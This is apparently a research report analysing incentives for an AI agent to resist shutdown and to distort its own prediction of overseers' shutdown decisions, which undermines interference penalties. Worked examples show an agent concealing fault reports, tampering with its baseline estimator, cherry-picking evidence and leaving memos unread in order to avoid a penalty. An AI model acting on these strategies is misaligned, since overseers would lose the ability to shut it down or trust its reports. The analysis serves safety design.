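# Incentives for an AI to distort its own predictions of overseers' shutdown decisions

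## How an AI can measure its own interference with shutdown

Many goals give an AI agent some reason to keep people from switching it off. One way to counter this is to penalize the agent for interfering with shutdown. Setting the penalty requires a prediction of how likely overseers would have been to shut the agent down if it had not influenced their decision. If the agent makes that prediction itself, some errors may lower its penalty, and the agent may then have reason to cause them.

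Few researchers have written about this exact case. The most closely related results come from work on reward tampering (an agent's interference with the process that computes its reward), on agents that learn their goals from people, and on scores that depend on what an agent believes. Applying any of these results to shutdown requires an inference.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements for a safe and useful agent. The agent must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the press, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The third requirement matters because developers may choose to build useful agents over ones that are merely easy to switch off.

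The requirements are in tension. An agent that is good at a task usually gets more of it done while it is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the more general claim that for almost any utility function (a rule that scores each outcome), an agent that maximises the score has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

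Suppose an agent has one task, worth 10 if the agent completes it and 0 if its overseers shut the agent down first, and that the agent always completes the task unless they do. Partway through, the system logs a fault report. If the agent leaves the report visible, the chance of shutdown is 0.6, so the expected value of the task is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the agent conceals the report, the chance of shutdown falls to 0.1 and the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that maximises expected task value therefore conceals the report.

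Soares and colleagues model an agent that can manipulate its overseers, sacrificing some task value to make a press of the shutdown button less likely. They prove that the agent prefers to do this whenever the value it gets for shutting down is low enough. In the fault-report example that value is 0, and the agent would give up to about 5.5 of the task's 10 points to conceal the report, because 0.9 × (10 − 5.5) is still slightly more than 4.

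Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the step from this kind of reasoning to predictions about real systems, because an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and these can outweigh what it gains by staying on. That objection seems right, and the example avoids it only by stipulating that the agent's score counts nothing but the task. How real systems behave is an empirical question, which tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) examine by inserting shutdown requests into agents' recorded tasks.

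### A penalty for interference

A designer can discourage an agent from interfering with shutdown by having it maximise its expected task value minus an interference penalty, λ|b − p|. Here p is the chance of shutdown under the plan the agent is considering, and b is an estimate of the baseline, which is the chance that the overseers would have shut the agent down had it not interfered. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between b and p matters, not its direction. The designer picks λ (lambda) to set how heavily interference counts.

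With λ = 20 and an honest estimate of 0.6, the two plans come out as follows.

| Plan | b | p | Expected task value | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault report visible | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Conceal the fault report | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The agent leaves the report where the overseers can see it. Partly concealing it would not help either, because each percentage point taken off the chance of shutdown adds 0.1 to expected task value but 0.2 to the penalty. In this simple setting, the penalty works whenever λ is larger than the value of the task and b is undistorted. This result may not hold if the agent can also alter b.

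The penalty applies whether the agent raises or lowers the probability of shutdown, because an agent can also have reason to bring shutdown about. Rewarding an agent for shutting down is one way to stop it from avoiding shutdown, but Soares and colleagues show that too large a reward gives it an incentive to get the button pressed, possibly by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. Suppose the reward for shutdown in the example were 12. Leaving the report visible would be worth 11.2, and making shutdown certain would be worth 12. A penalty of 20 × 0.4 = 8 would reduce the value of making shutdown certain to 4, so the agent would prefer to leave the report visible.

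A penalty on the change in p can cover ways of avoiding shutdown that a list of forbidden acts might omit. Thornley considers training an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button, but doubts that the dislike would be broad enough. If trainers punish the agent every time it blocks the button, it might learn only not to block the button. It could still hide behaviour that people would object to, argue misleadingly against pressing the button, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. All of these lower the chance of shutdown, so λ|b − p| penalises them without a list, as long as the agent's forecasts of b and p are accurate.

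Because it is this broad, the penalty also applies to behavior that nobody objects to. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra care to ensure the sub-agents it builds will obey shutdown commands. This might reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press the button, so the agent would lower the chance of shutdown without manipulating anyone. In a comment on the forum post *the shutdown problem three theorems*, Thornley agrees that people do not want agents to hold the chance of shutdown constant in every situation. A workable penalty therefore needs a baseline that already allows for the effects of honest good work, which makes the baseline harder to estimate.

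Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties in general. They considered adding explicit penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button, and judged the approach unsatisfactory. The agent still gains from avoiding shutdown, so it has reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition misses. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Applied to λ|b − p|, the objection suggests that if every way of lowering p is penalized, the agent would look for ways to change b.

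### Rules that no task gain can outweigh

The penalty in the example deters concealment only because λ is larger than the value of the task. If the task were worth 25 and λ stayed at 20, concealment would win by 12.5 to 10. Thornley raises the same worry about trained aversions, which may be strong enough to deter an agent during training but not in deployment, when it finds an opportunity far larger than any it has met before.

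Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an agent that gets a fixed bonus for complying with its human's shutdown instruction. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain on its task by disobeying. If the agent has many tasks, the possible gains add up, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. Choosing a larger finite bonus therefore only postpones the problem. An infinite bonus does not work either, because every obedient plan would then score infinity and the agent could not tell a good one from a poor one.

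They avoid this problem with lexical priority, which ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares plans first on compliance with the shutdown instruction and considers task value only to break ties, so no task gain, however large, can outweigh a loss in compliance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give learning algorithms for this kind of ordering, which maximise one reward and then a second without reducing the first, and use them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

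Strict priority works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an agent whose top priority is "do not kill" might refuse to drive to get coffee. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle, because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. That defence applies to an instruction the overseers have already given, but less well to a rule of the form "first make |b − p| as small as possible", since almost anything an agent does will slightly change the forecast chance of shutdown. The agent would choose between plans based on tiny gaps, including gaps caused by errors in b, before it considered the task at all. A designer would probably have to treat gaps below some threshold as zero.

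*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five utilities, with weights far enough apart that the higher ones dominate. In order, they are deference to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The second penalises the absolute change in the agent's own estimate of the chance that the off-switch works. This penalty is close in form to |b − p|, but it concerns whether the switch works, not whether anyone would press it.

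### Why nobody can observe the baseline

Both designs depend on b, which nobody can look up once the agent has interfered. If the agent conceals the fault report, the overseers decide without seeing it, and what they would have done after seeing it is counterfactual. The notation in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the difference clear. It uses a subscript on a variable to denote the value that variable would take under a given action, so S with the subscript "leave" is whether shutdown happens if the report stays visible, and S with the subscript "conceal" is whether it happens if the report is concealed. The baseline, b, is the probability of the first event, and p is the probability of the second. Only one of the two events can occur in any single run.

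Honest behaviour does not reveal the number either. If the agent leaves the report visible and the overseers shut it down, that outcome is consistent with a baseline of 0.6, but also with 0.3 or 0.95. With enough similar runs without interference, someone could check the estimate against how often shutdown followed. But this assumes that those runs resemble the one with interference, and an agent is most likely to interfere when something unusual is at stake. Asking the overseers afterwards what they would have done produces useful evidence, though they would be answering with hindsight, and possibly after the agent has influenced them.

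So b has to come from a baseline estimator, the part of the AI that predicts what the overseers would have done. This can be a separate module or one use of the AI's general model of the world. The AI also forecasts p, and the overseers' actual response to the plan it carries out is at least evidence about that forecast. But when the plan interferes, the AI never observes a response that would test b.

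The measurement also depends on what "had it not interfered" means. A similar choice arises in research on side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) penalises an agent according to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares several candidates for that state. One is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This is a poor fit for shutdown, since an agent that never began its task would have produced no fault report. Another candidate compares acting with not acting at each separate step. This suits the example better, because doing nothing when the report appears leaves it visible. One step later, however, the comparison starts from a world in which the report is already hidden, and the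 baseline probability of shutdown has dropped to 0.1. The agent would therefore be penalised for hiding the report but not for keeping it hidden.

### Instrumental goals and causal influence diagrams

An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it raises the score the agent is maximising. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions: the agent can cause the event, and the event increases the agent's reward. Concealing the report meets both conditions when there is no penalty.

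Researchers look for instrumental goals with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the score it maximises and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from a decision through that variable to the score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. If the designers instead score it on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original users, there is no longer a path through opinions to the score, so the system has no incentive to change them.

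In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model shutdown in the same way. The agent's first decision affects what the human asks for, the agent sees the request before deciding whether to obey, and that decision affects whether it shuts down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which can steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop.

The test can show that an instrumental goal is absent, because there can be none without a path, whatever the numbers. It can't show that one is present. Everitt and colleagues caution that a path means only that one variable can depend on another, not that it does. In the fault report example, the diagram has an arrow from the agent's decision to the chance of shutdown and another from that chance to the score, whatever the value of λ. With λ = 20 and an honest baseline, the agent has no reason to lower the chance of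 shutdown. With λ = 5, it has a reason to, because concealment scores 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 and leaving the report visible scores 4.

The interference penalty adds a second path to the diagram. The score now depends on b, which comes from the baseline estimator. If the agent's actions can affect the estimator, its training data or its inputs, arrows run from the agent's decision through the estimate to the score. Influencing the estimate is then a possible instrumental goal. Whether it is an actual one depends on what the agent would gain from a change in b and what it would lose by making that change.

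## What counts as distorting the prediction, and when it pays

A distortion is any change that makes the baseline estimate less accurate in a direction that favors the agent's objective. Some changes that shrink the interference penalty are not distortions. In the fault-report example, where the overseers would shut the agent down with probability 0.6 if they saw the report, the penalty could be too low in at least five ways.

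| What happens | Case in the example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model tampering | The agent edits the baseline estimator so that it reads 0.1 | The estimate |
| Avoiding or selecting evidence | The agent leaves unopened a message about how the overseers treat such faults | The estimate |
| Biased weighing of evidence | The agent has read the message but gives it almost no weight | The estimate |
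| Persuasion | The agent convinces the overseers that such faults are harmless | The overseers' likely decision |
| Unsought error | The estimator learned from records that predate a stricter shutdown policy | Nothing, since the estimate was wrong from the start |

Tampering, avoiding evidence and biased weighing are distortions of belief because they change the estimate without changing the overseers. Persuasion changes the overseers' decision itself. An accidental error makes the estimate wrong, but no objective caused it.

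### How each one works

Model tampering can target the estimator, its training data or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues describe similar options for an agent that tampers with its reward. The agent may rewrite the program that computes the reward, interfere with the human feedback that trains the program, or feed the program false observations, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination. To distort a shutdown prediction, an agent could edit the estimator's code, delete records of past shutdowns, or feed the estimator a doctored fault report.

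*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) comes closer to the baseline estimator because it considers an agent whose reward depends on its own beliefs. Such an agent could overwrite a stored belief, or replace its belief-updating routine with one that treats every observation as evidence for the most rewarding conclusion. The paper leaves open whether strict Bayesian updating would rule this out. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a correct updating rule does not protect the memory that holds the result.

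Corrupting the routine is probably more useful to the agent than overwriting one belief, because a single edit affects every later decision. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents corruption of a reward signal as a function from the true signal to the one the agent receives. For the baseline estimator, the worst such function would return p regardless of the honest estimate, making the penalty zero for every plan.

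An agent can avoid evidence without access to the estimator's code. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on people who turn down free, useful information. They may have reason to do so when the information affects their wellbeing directly, not only through the decisions it informs. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the review gives the example of dieters who prefer not to know how many calories are in a dessert. The interference penalty may put an agent in a similar position because b enters its score directly, but whether ignorance lowers the penalty depends on how the penalty treats an uncertain estimate.

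Selecting evidence can shift the estimate more predictably. Suppose the overseers have seen 50 similar fault reports and shut the system down after 30 of them, but a lenient night shift handled 20 of the 50 and shut it down only twice. An agent that looks up only the night-shift records has accurate data, but it will estimate the probability of shutdown at 0.1 instead of 0.6 if its estimator treats those records as a fair sample.

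People also weigh evidence in biased ways. *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) proposes that people who want to reach a particular conclusion recall and evaluate beliefs in the ways most likely to lead to it, but only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this happens when reward partly shapes how a brain forms beliefs. If so, an AI might acquire the same habit in training where low estimates of b led to higher reward. The need for a justification might also limit the AI's bias if overseers can inspect the estimator's reasoning. For example, if 30 of 50 recorded incidents ended in shutdown, an estimate of 0.5 would be easier to defend than one of 0.1.

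Persuasion differs from all of these because the forecast can turn out to be right. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail as a result. An agent could similarly announce that its overseers will surely let it run through a minor fault. Overseers who trust its forecasts might then let it run, and checking the forecast against the outcome would reveal no mistake.

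Whether persuasion lowers the penalty depends on how the designer defines the baseline b. If persuasion counts as interference, b stays at 0.6 while p falls, and the agent is penalized for the gap. If the estimator starts from the overseers' current views, b falls with p and the penalty disappears. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that an agent can have reason to shape the people who enforce its goals, as it would any other part of its environment.

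An accidental error can lower the penalty as much as tampering does, and developers can't tell the two apart from a single wrong prediction, but a controlled comparison can help separate them. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to complete tasks and then grade their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward depended on the true quality of the answer. On summarization, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it was not. So the models were overconfident by about 0.55 even without a reward for high grades, and tying the reward to the grade added roughly 0.37. Developers could similarly train a baseline estimator with and without the interference penalty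 and check whether its errors differ.

### What tampering earns

Suppose the agent can spend 1 to make the estimator output 0.1, and then conceals the fault report. As before, λ is 20.

| Plan | b | p | Expected task value | Cost of tampering | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault report visible | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Conceal the fault report | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
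| Alter the estimator, then conceal the report | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Tampering followed by concealment scores 8, twice the 4 that honesty scores, if the agent evaluates the plan with the altered estimator. An agent that used the estimator it holds when choosing would score the plan much lower. With the altered estimator, raising λ does not help, because λ multiplies a gap of zero. Concealment without a penalty scores 9, so the plan beats honesty as long as tampering lowers the score by less than 5.

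Altering the estimator and then leaving the report visible would be a bad plan, because the estimate would be 0.1 and the chance of shutdown 0.6, giving a penalty of 10 and a score of −7. The agent gains from an estimate that matches p, so an agent that wanted to be shut down would distort the estimate upwards.

Even a slight bias in weighing evidence can benefit the agent if the bias has no downside. Suppose the agent can set the chance of shutdown, p, anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6 by blurring the fault report. If its estimate, b, falls in that range, its best response is to make p equal to b, which avoids the penalty and gives an expected task value of 10 × (1 − b). Lowering the estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore raises that value from 5 to 6, before subtracting any losses from tampering.

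Suppose the overseers also have a one in five chance of noticing the altered estimator and shutting the agent down because of it. The overall chance of shutdown rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and the expected task value falls to 7.2. With b at 0.1, the penalty is 3.6 and the score is 2.6, so tampering is no longer worthwhile. But an agent that foresees this could set the estimator to 0.28 instead, which would remove the penalty and raise the score to 6.2. It would also have reason to make discovery less likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues similarly that reward tampering gives an agent reason to stay switched on and to deceive people who might stop it.

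### Why lexical priority does not help

Lexical priority stops a valuable task from outweighing the penalty but does not stop tampering. The measured gap between b and p is 0 whether the agent leaves the report visible or alters the estimator and then conceals the report. Because the two plans tie on interference, the agent chooses by task value, and it tampers because that plan has a value of 8 rather than 4.

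The problem gets worse if every honest plan shows a small gap. Suppose the agent's routine progress updates reassure the overseers slightly, so that with the fault report in full view b is 0.6 and p is 0.59. With λ = 20, this gap lowers the agent's score by 0.2, so the agent would give up at most 0.2 of task value to remove it. A strictly lexical agent would give up any amount of task value to make the estimator read 0.59, even though the overseers would be just as likely to shut it down as before. If the designer treats small gaps as zero to prevent this, the honest plan and the tampering plan tie again, and the agent again chooses tampering for its higher task value.

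Nayebi's ranked utilities may have the same weakness, because the utility that protects the off-switch depends on the agent's own expectation that the switch works. Nayebi's proofs assume that the agent updates its beliefs correctly from its observations. They allow for small errors in learned versions of the utilities and bound the resulting chance of failure, but an agent that could edit its beliefs could create errors of any size. It might disable the switch without lowering its expectation that the switch works, and so lose none of that utility.

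### Incentive, ability and disposition

An agent can have an incentive to tamper without being able to. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if its best possible score would be higher if it also controlled that variable. For the baseline estimator, the best score is 9 with control and 4 without, so the incentive exists even if the estimator runs on a computer that the agent can't reach. They compare such cases to wishing that gravity were weaker. Wishing can't change gravity, but an agent might find a route to the estimator that its designers overlooked.

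An agent's ability to distort its prediction also depends on how well it plans. Majha and colleagues ran simulated agents in small grid worlds containing a special tile, which replaced the agent's rewards or observations with the best possible ones. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. The tile did not alter the agents' beliefs, so this is evidence about baseline estimators only by analogy.

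A system's disposition, meaning what it tends to do, is separate from both. A system that could benefit from tampering may have learned other tendencies in training that stop it. A system may also come to distort its estimates without working out that it benefits from doing so. In Africa and Ting's experiment, training that rewarded high grades was enough to inflate them, and the set-up did not require the models to plan. The gain of 5 in the fault-report example therefore shows what a score-maximising agent would do if it could reach the estimator, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular trained system.

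### Does the agent need accurate beliefs?

Distorted beliefs can lead to bad plans, which may hurt an agent more than the reduced penalty helps it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more precise claim. They consider an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. From this agent's choices alone, they show how to recover an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

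√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.6, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If the theorem applied to shutdown, an agent this competent could not plan as though a 0.6 chance of shutdown were 0.1.

The theorem still leaves room for distortion. It assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false if shutdown is permanent. The error can also be large relative to P when P is small, as it may be if shutdowns are rare. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, though the models recovered from randomized agents are less accurate. Both papers' results are about the model implicit in an agent's choices, and a separate baseline estimator's output could be wrong without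 affecting those choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a model needs to capture only what is relevant to its purpose.

Accuracy matters most when the agent uses one model for both planning and the penalty. Suppose the agent alters the model so that it predicts a 0.1 chance of shutdown with the report visible. Concealment then seems pointless, because the model predicts 0.1 whether or not the report is hidden. If concealment takes any effort, the agent leaves the report where it is, and the overseers shut it down with probability 0.6. The agent has given up 1 unit of value to tamper with the model, and its expected task value is still only 4, so it would have done better to leave the model alone.

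An agent that plans ahead could avoid this by concealing the report first, while its beliefs are accurate, and then altering the model before the system computes the penalty. The false belief would then harm only its later decisions, such as how it handles the next fault report.

If the estimator is separate, the agent does not face this problem in either order. Its planning model still predicts a 0.6 chance of shutdown if the report stays visible, so it conceals the report, while the estimator outputs 0.1.

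Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They argue that an idealised agent that maximises a reward signal will use the box once it considers the box likely enough to exist. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.4 out of 1 without the box, a 0.625 probability that the box exists is enough. The agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it still receives information about the world and can plan. An agent with a separate baseline estimator is in much the same position.

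Two of their other agents can benefit from the box only by giving up information about their real environment, and both use it anyway. One has a goal defined by its observations. The other tries to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake avoids relying on the box. Losing information therefore deters an agent only if it needs that information to score well.

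These agents had nothing to lose, because nothing in their environment could change or destroy them. When Ring and Orseau drop that assumption, the agents that would have to blind themselves to use the box have a reason not to, since they may need real information to survive. An agent that its overseers can shut down similarly needs to know what they are likely to do. But it can get this from its planning model, so the threat of shutdown gives it no reason to keep a separate estimator accurate.

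Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction for observations in their paper on reward tampering. If the agent and its reward function share observations, the agent has some reason to keep them informative, because it uses them to choose its actions. If the reward function has its own observations, the agent lacks that reason, and its net incentive to tamper with them is stronger. This suggests a trade-off for designers of baseline estimators, since a separate module may be easier for overseers to inspect, but the agent loses less by corrupting it.

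## Why a penalty that depends on belief can reward ignorance

If the interference penalty depends on what the agent believes, the agent can score higher by leaving evidence about the baseline unread, even if it updates its beliefs perfectly and does not tamper with its estimator. A well-known theorem in decision theory seems to rule this out, so the theorem's assumptions matter.

### Good's theorem

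In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximizing expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

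The proof is short. Let P(s, e) be the probability that the world is in state s and the evidence turns out to be e, and let u(a, s) be the utility of action a in state s. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one action for every possible e, so the best it can expect is

maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each e, and expects

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).

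The second amount is at least as large as the first, because choosing the best action separately for each e can't do worse than choosing one action for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government trying to maximize its citizens' total income. Giving each US state the tax regime that suits it best does at least as well as imposing any single regime on the whole country. This holds only in expectation, since evidence can mislead in a particular case.

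Good extended the argument to evidence an agent already holds by treating checking one's own records as an observation. The extended argument would therefore cover an AI that has logs of past shutdowns but has not yet read them.

The evidence has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow point out means that getting it involves nothing the agent counts as a drawback. Looking must not change the facts in question. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The agent also has to expect to update correctly and then choose the best action. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) list further conditions, including that the agent's choice of action does not change the probabilities of the states. They also note that information can be harmful because of how other people react to what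 someone learns. Skyrms shows that agents that "manage the news", choosing acts for what those acts would indicate, may also refuse free information.

The proof also assumes that u(a, s) depends only on the action and the state, so looking can change which action the agent picks but not what an action is worth in a given state. If the score depends on the agent's own credence (the probability it assigns to something) as well, looking can change the utilities themselves, and the inequality no longer follows.

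The same problem affects the informal argument that an agent can always ignore what it has learned. The agent can still take the action it would have taken without the information, but its credence has changed, so that action may score lower. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes a similar effect with a different cause. It considers a cautious agent that has a range of probability estimates and judges each plan by its lowest expected value across that range. Free information can hurt this agent if it has to act on the signal, but not if it is allowed to ignore the signal.

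### Utility that depends on beliefs

Economists have studied this situation in people, who often care about their beliefs as well as about outcomes. Matthew Rabin's lecture slides, *Belief-Based Utility* (2016), describe a worker whose utility is pay minus effort plus 3√c, where c is the worker's credence that they are good at the job. Suppose c is 1/4. The job would pay about 0.73 on average for almost no effort, but doing it would show the worker whether they are good at it. The 3√c term is 1.5 if they never find out and averages 0.75 if they do. The worker turns the job down because the expected loss of 0.75 is slightly more than the pay.

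This worker avoids evidence but believes whatever the evidence supports. In other models, people can distort the beliefs themselves. In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled workers who choose a hazardous industry, then play down the hazard to reduce their fear, and may neglect safety equipment as a result. Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, gives the example of a chemical plant that is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Working there is worth 2 if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous. A worker takes the job during a downturn, when the alternative is worth −4 for certain. Once the economy recovers, the alternative is worth 0 and the plant is still worth −1 on average, so the worker should leave. But if fear has led the worker to lower their credence that the plant is poisonous below 1/3, the plant looks better than the alternative and they stay.

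Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, explain why we should expect some distortion in people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. They ask which beliefs would make a person's life go best on average, counting the pleasure of anticipation. A little optimism adds pleasure roughly in proportion to its size. It does much less harm at first, because someone already close to the best decision loses almost nothing by shifting it slightly. Accurate beliefs are therefore rarely best by this measure. In their model, investors overestimate the returns on their own investments and take too much risk.

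In this model, the main limit on distortion is bad decisions, which do more harm as beliefs move further from the truth. People also can't believe in impossible events, so they may overrate a lottery ticket's chances but can't expect to win without a ticket. Some models add a direct penalty for distorting beliefs, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Yang measures it from the person's earlier belief, while *Wishful Thinking* measures it from the beliefs that an objective observer would hold.

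The same reasoning may apply to an agent that uses one model both to plan and to estimate the baseline, although these papers are about people. Suppose that underestimating the baseline by e reduces the agent's penalty by 20e but loses it ke² through worse plans. The net gain, 20e − ke², is largest when e = 10/k. If k is 100, the best error is 0.1 and the agent gains 1. A larger k makes the best error smaller but never zero. If a separate model estimates the baseline, its errors barely affect the agent's plans, so k is close to zero.

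### The unread memo

A Bayesian agent can't choose its beliefs in this way, but it may be able to choose which evidence it observes. The following example was invented for this report.

An agent must choose between two jobs. Its overseers have either a lenient policy, with a baseline of 0.2, or a strict one, with a baseline of 0.8, and the agent considers the two equally likely. An unopened memo states which policy is in force, and reading it takes no time or effort. Job A is worth 10 if finished and doesn't affect the overseers' decision. Job B is worth 18 if finished, but it passes control of shutdown to an automatic scheduler that stops half of all jobs, so the chance of shutdown is 0.5 under either policy. As before, λ is 20.

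Suppose the penalty depends on the gap between the chance of shutdown and the agent's average estimate of the baseline. If the agent doesn't read the memo, that average is 0.5. Job B then has no measured gap and scores 18 × 0.5 = 9. Job A scores 5, so the agent picks job B.

If the memo reveals the lenient policy, job A scores 10 × 0.8 = 8. Job B now has a gap of 0.3, so a penalty of 6 reduces its score to 3, and the agent picks job A. If the memo reveals the strict policy, job A scores 2 and job B again scores 3, so the agent picks job B. Before deciding whether to read the memo, the agent expects to score (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 if it reads it and 9 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 3.5 to avoid reading it.

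| What the agent knows | Job A | Job B, penalty on distance from the average estimate | Job B, penalty on expected distance from the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo unread | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Policy is lenient | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy is strict | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The condition about u(a, s) fails. Under the lenient policy, job B scores 9 if the agent has not read the memo and 3 if it has, even though the action and the policy are the same.

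Job B interferes just as much in both cases. It raises the chance of shutdown by 0.3 under the lenient policy and lowers it by 0.3 under the strict one. These changes cancel when the agent averages the two possible baselines. The resulting 0.5 is a correct forecast given what the agent knows, but the penalty exists to protect the overseers' decision, and job B overrides that decision under either policy.

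A larger λ strengthens the agent's incentive to avoid the memo. If λ were 24, job B would score 1.8 under the strict policy, so an agent that had read the memo would always choose job A and would expect 5 instead of 5.5. Not reading the memo would still yield 9, so the advantage of ignorance would rise from 3.5 to 4.

### Why the agent gains without expecting a lower estimate

The agent does not avoid the memo because it expects bad news. Its estimate will move to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, and the average of those is the 0.5 it started with. This is a case of conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a Bayesian's expected credence after seeing evidence equals its credence before. It follows from the laws of probability:

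P(H) = P(E) P(H | E) + P(not E) P(H | not E).

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that the rule covers the size of a change as well as its direction, so a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. If an agent with a credence of 0.5 thinks a test has a 10% chance of lowering that credence to 0.05, the agent must expect the other 90% of results to raise it to 0.55 on average.

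A Bayesian agent therefore can't choose evidence that it expects to lower its own estimate. If it looked up only the lenient night shift's records, they wouldn't mislead it as long as it allowed for how it had picked them. It could still expect them to mislead a separate estimator, because the rule limits only what the agent expects to happen to its own credence.

What a Bayesian can choose is how much to learn, and this matters when the score is a curved function of credence. In the memo example, let q be the agent's credence that the policy is strict. With the penalty on distance from the average estimate, job B scores

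9 − 12|q − 0.5|.

Graphed against q, job B's score forms a tent with its peak at q = 0.5, where the agent starts, so evidence that moves q in either direction lowers the score. A less reliable memo would lower the agent's expected score by less. If the memo named the right policy 60% of the time, q would move to 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent would expect 7.8. It would expect 6.25 if the memo were right 75% of the time, and 5.5 if the memo were always right.

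When beliefs matter in themselves, better information can do less harm than poor information. In Yang's model, poor information can hurt people by raising fears that it doesn't settle, while good information can help by settling them. Rabin's slides link people's desire for information to the shape of their utility function. People avoid information if their utility is concave in credence, as 3√c is, and seek it for its own sake if their utility is convex. If their utility is linear, they want information only to make better decisions.

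As a function of the baseline estimate, the interference penalty is a straight line on either side of the plan's chance of shutdown. Ignorance therefore lowers the penalty only if the agent considers baselines on both sides of that chance possible. In the fault-report example, concealment sets the chance of shutdown at 0.1. Suppose the agent thinks the honest baseline is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The possible gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The average baseline is 0.6, which also gives a gap of 0.5. The agent can't lower its penalty by staying uncertain, because concealment makes shutdown less likely than either baseline.

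### Repairing the penalty

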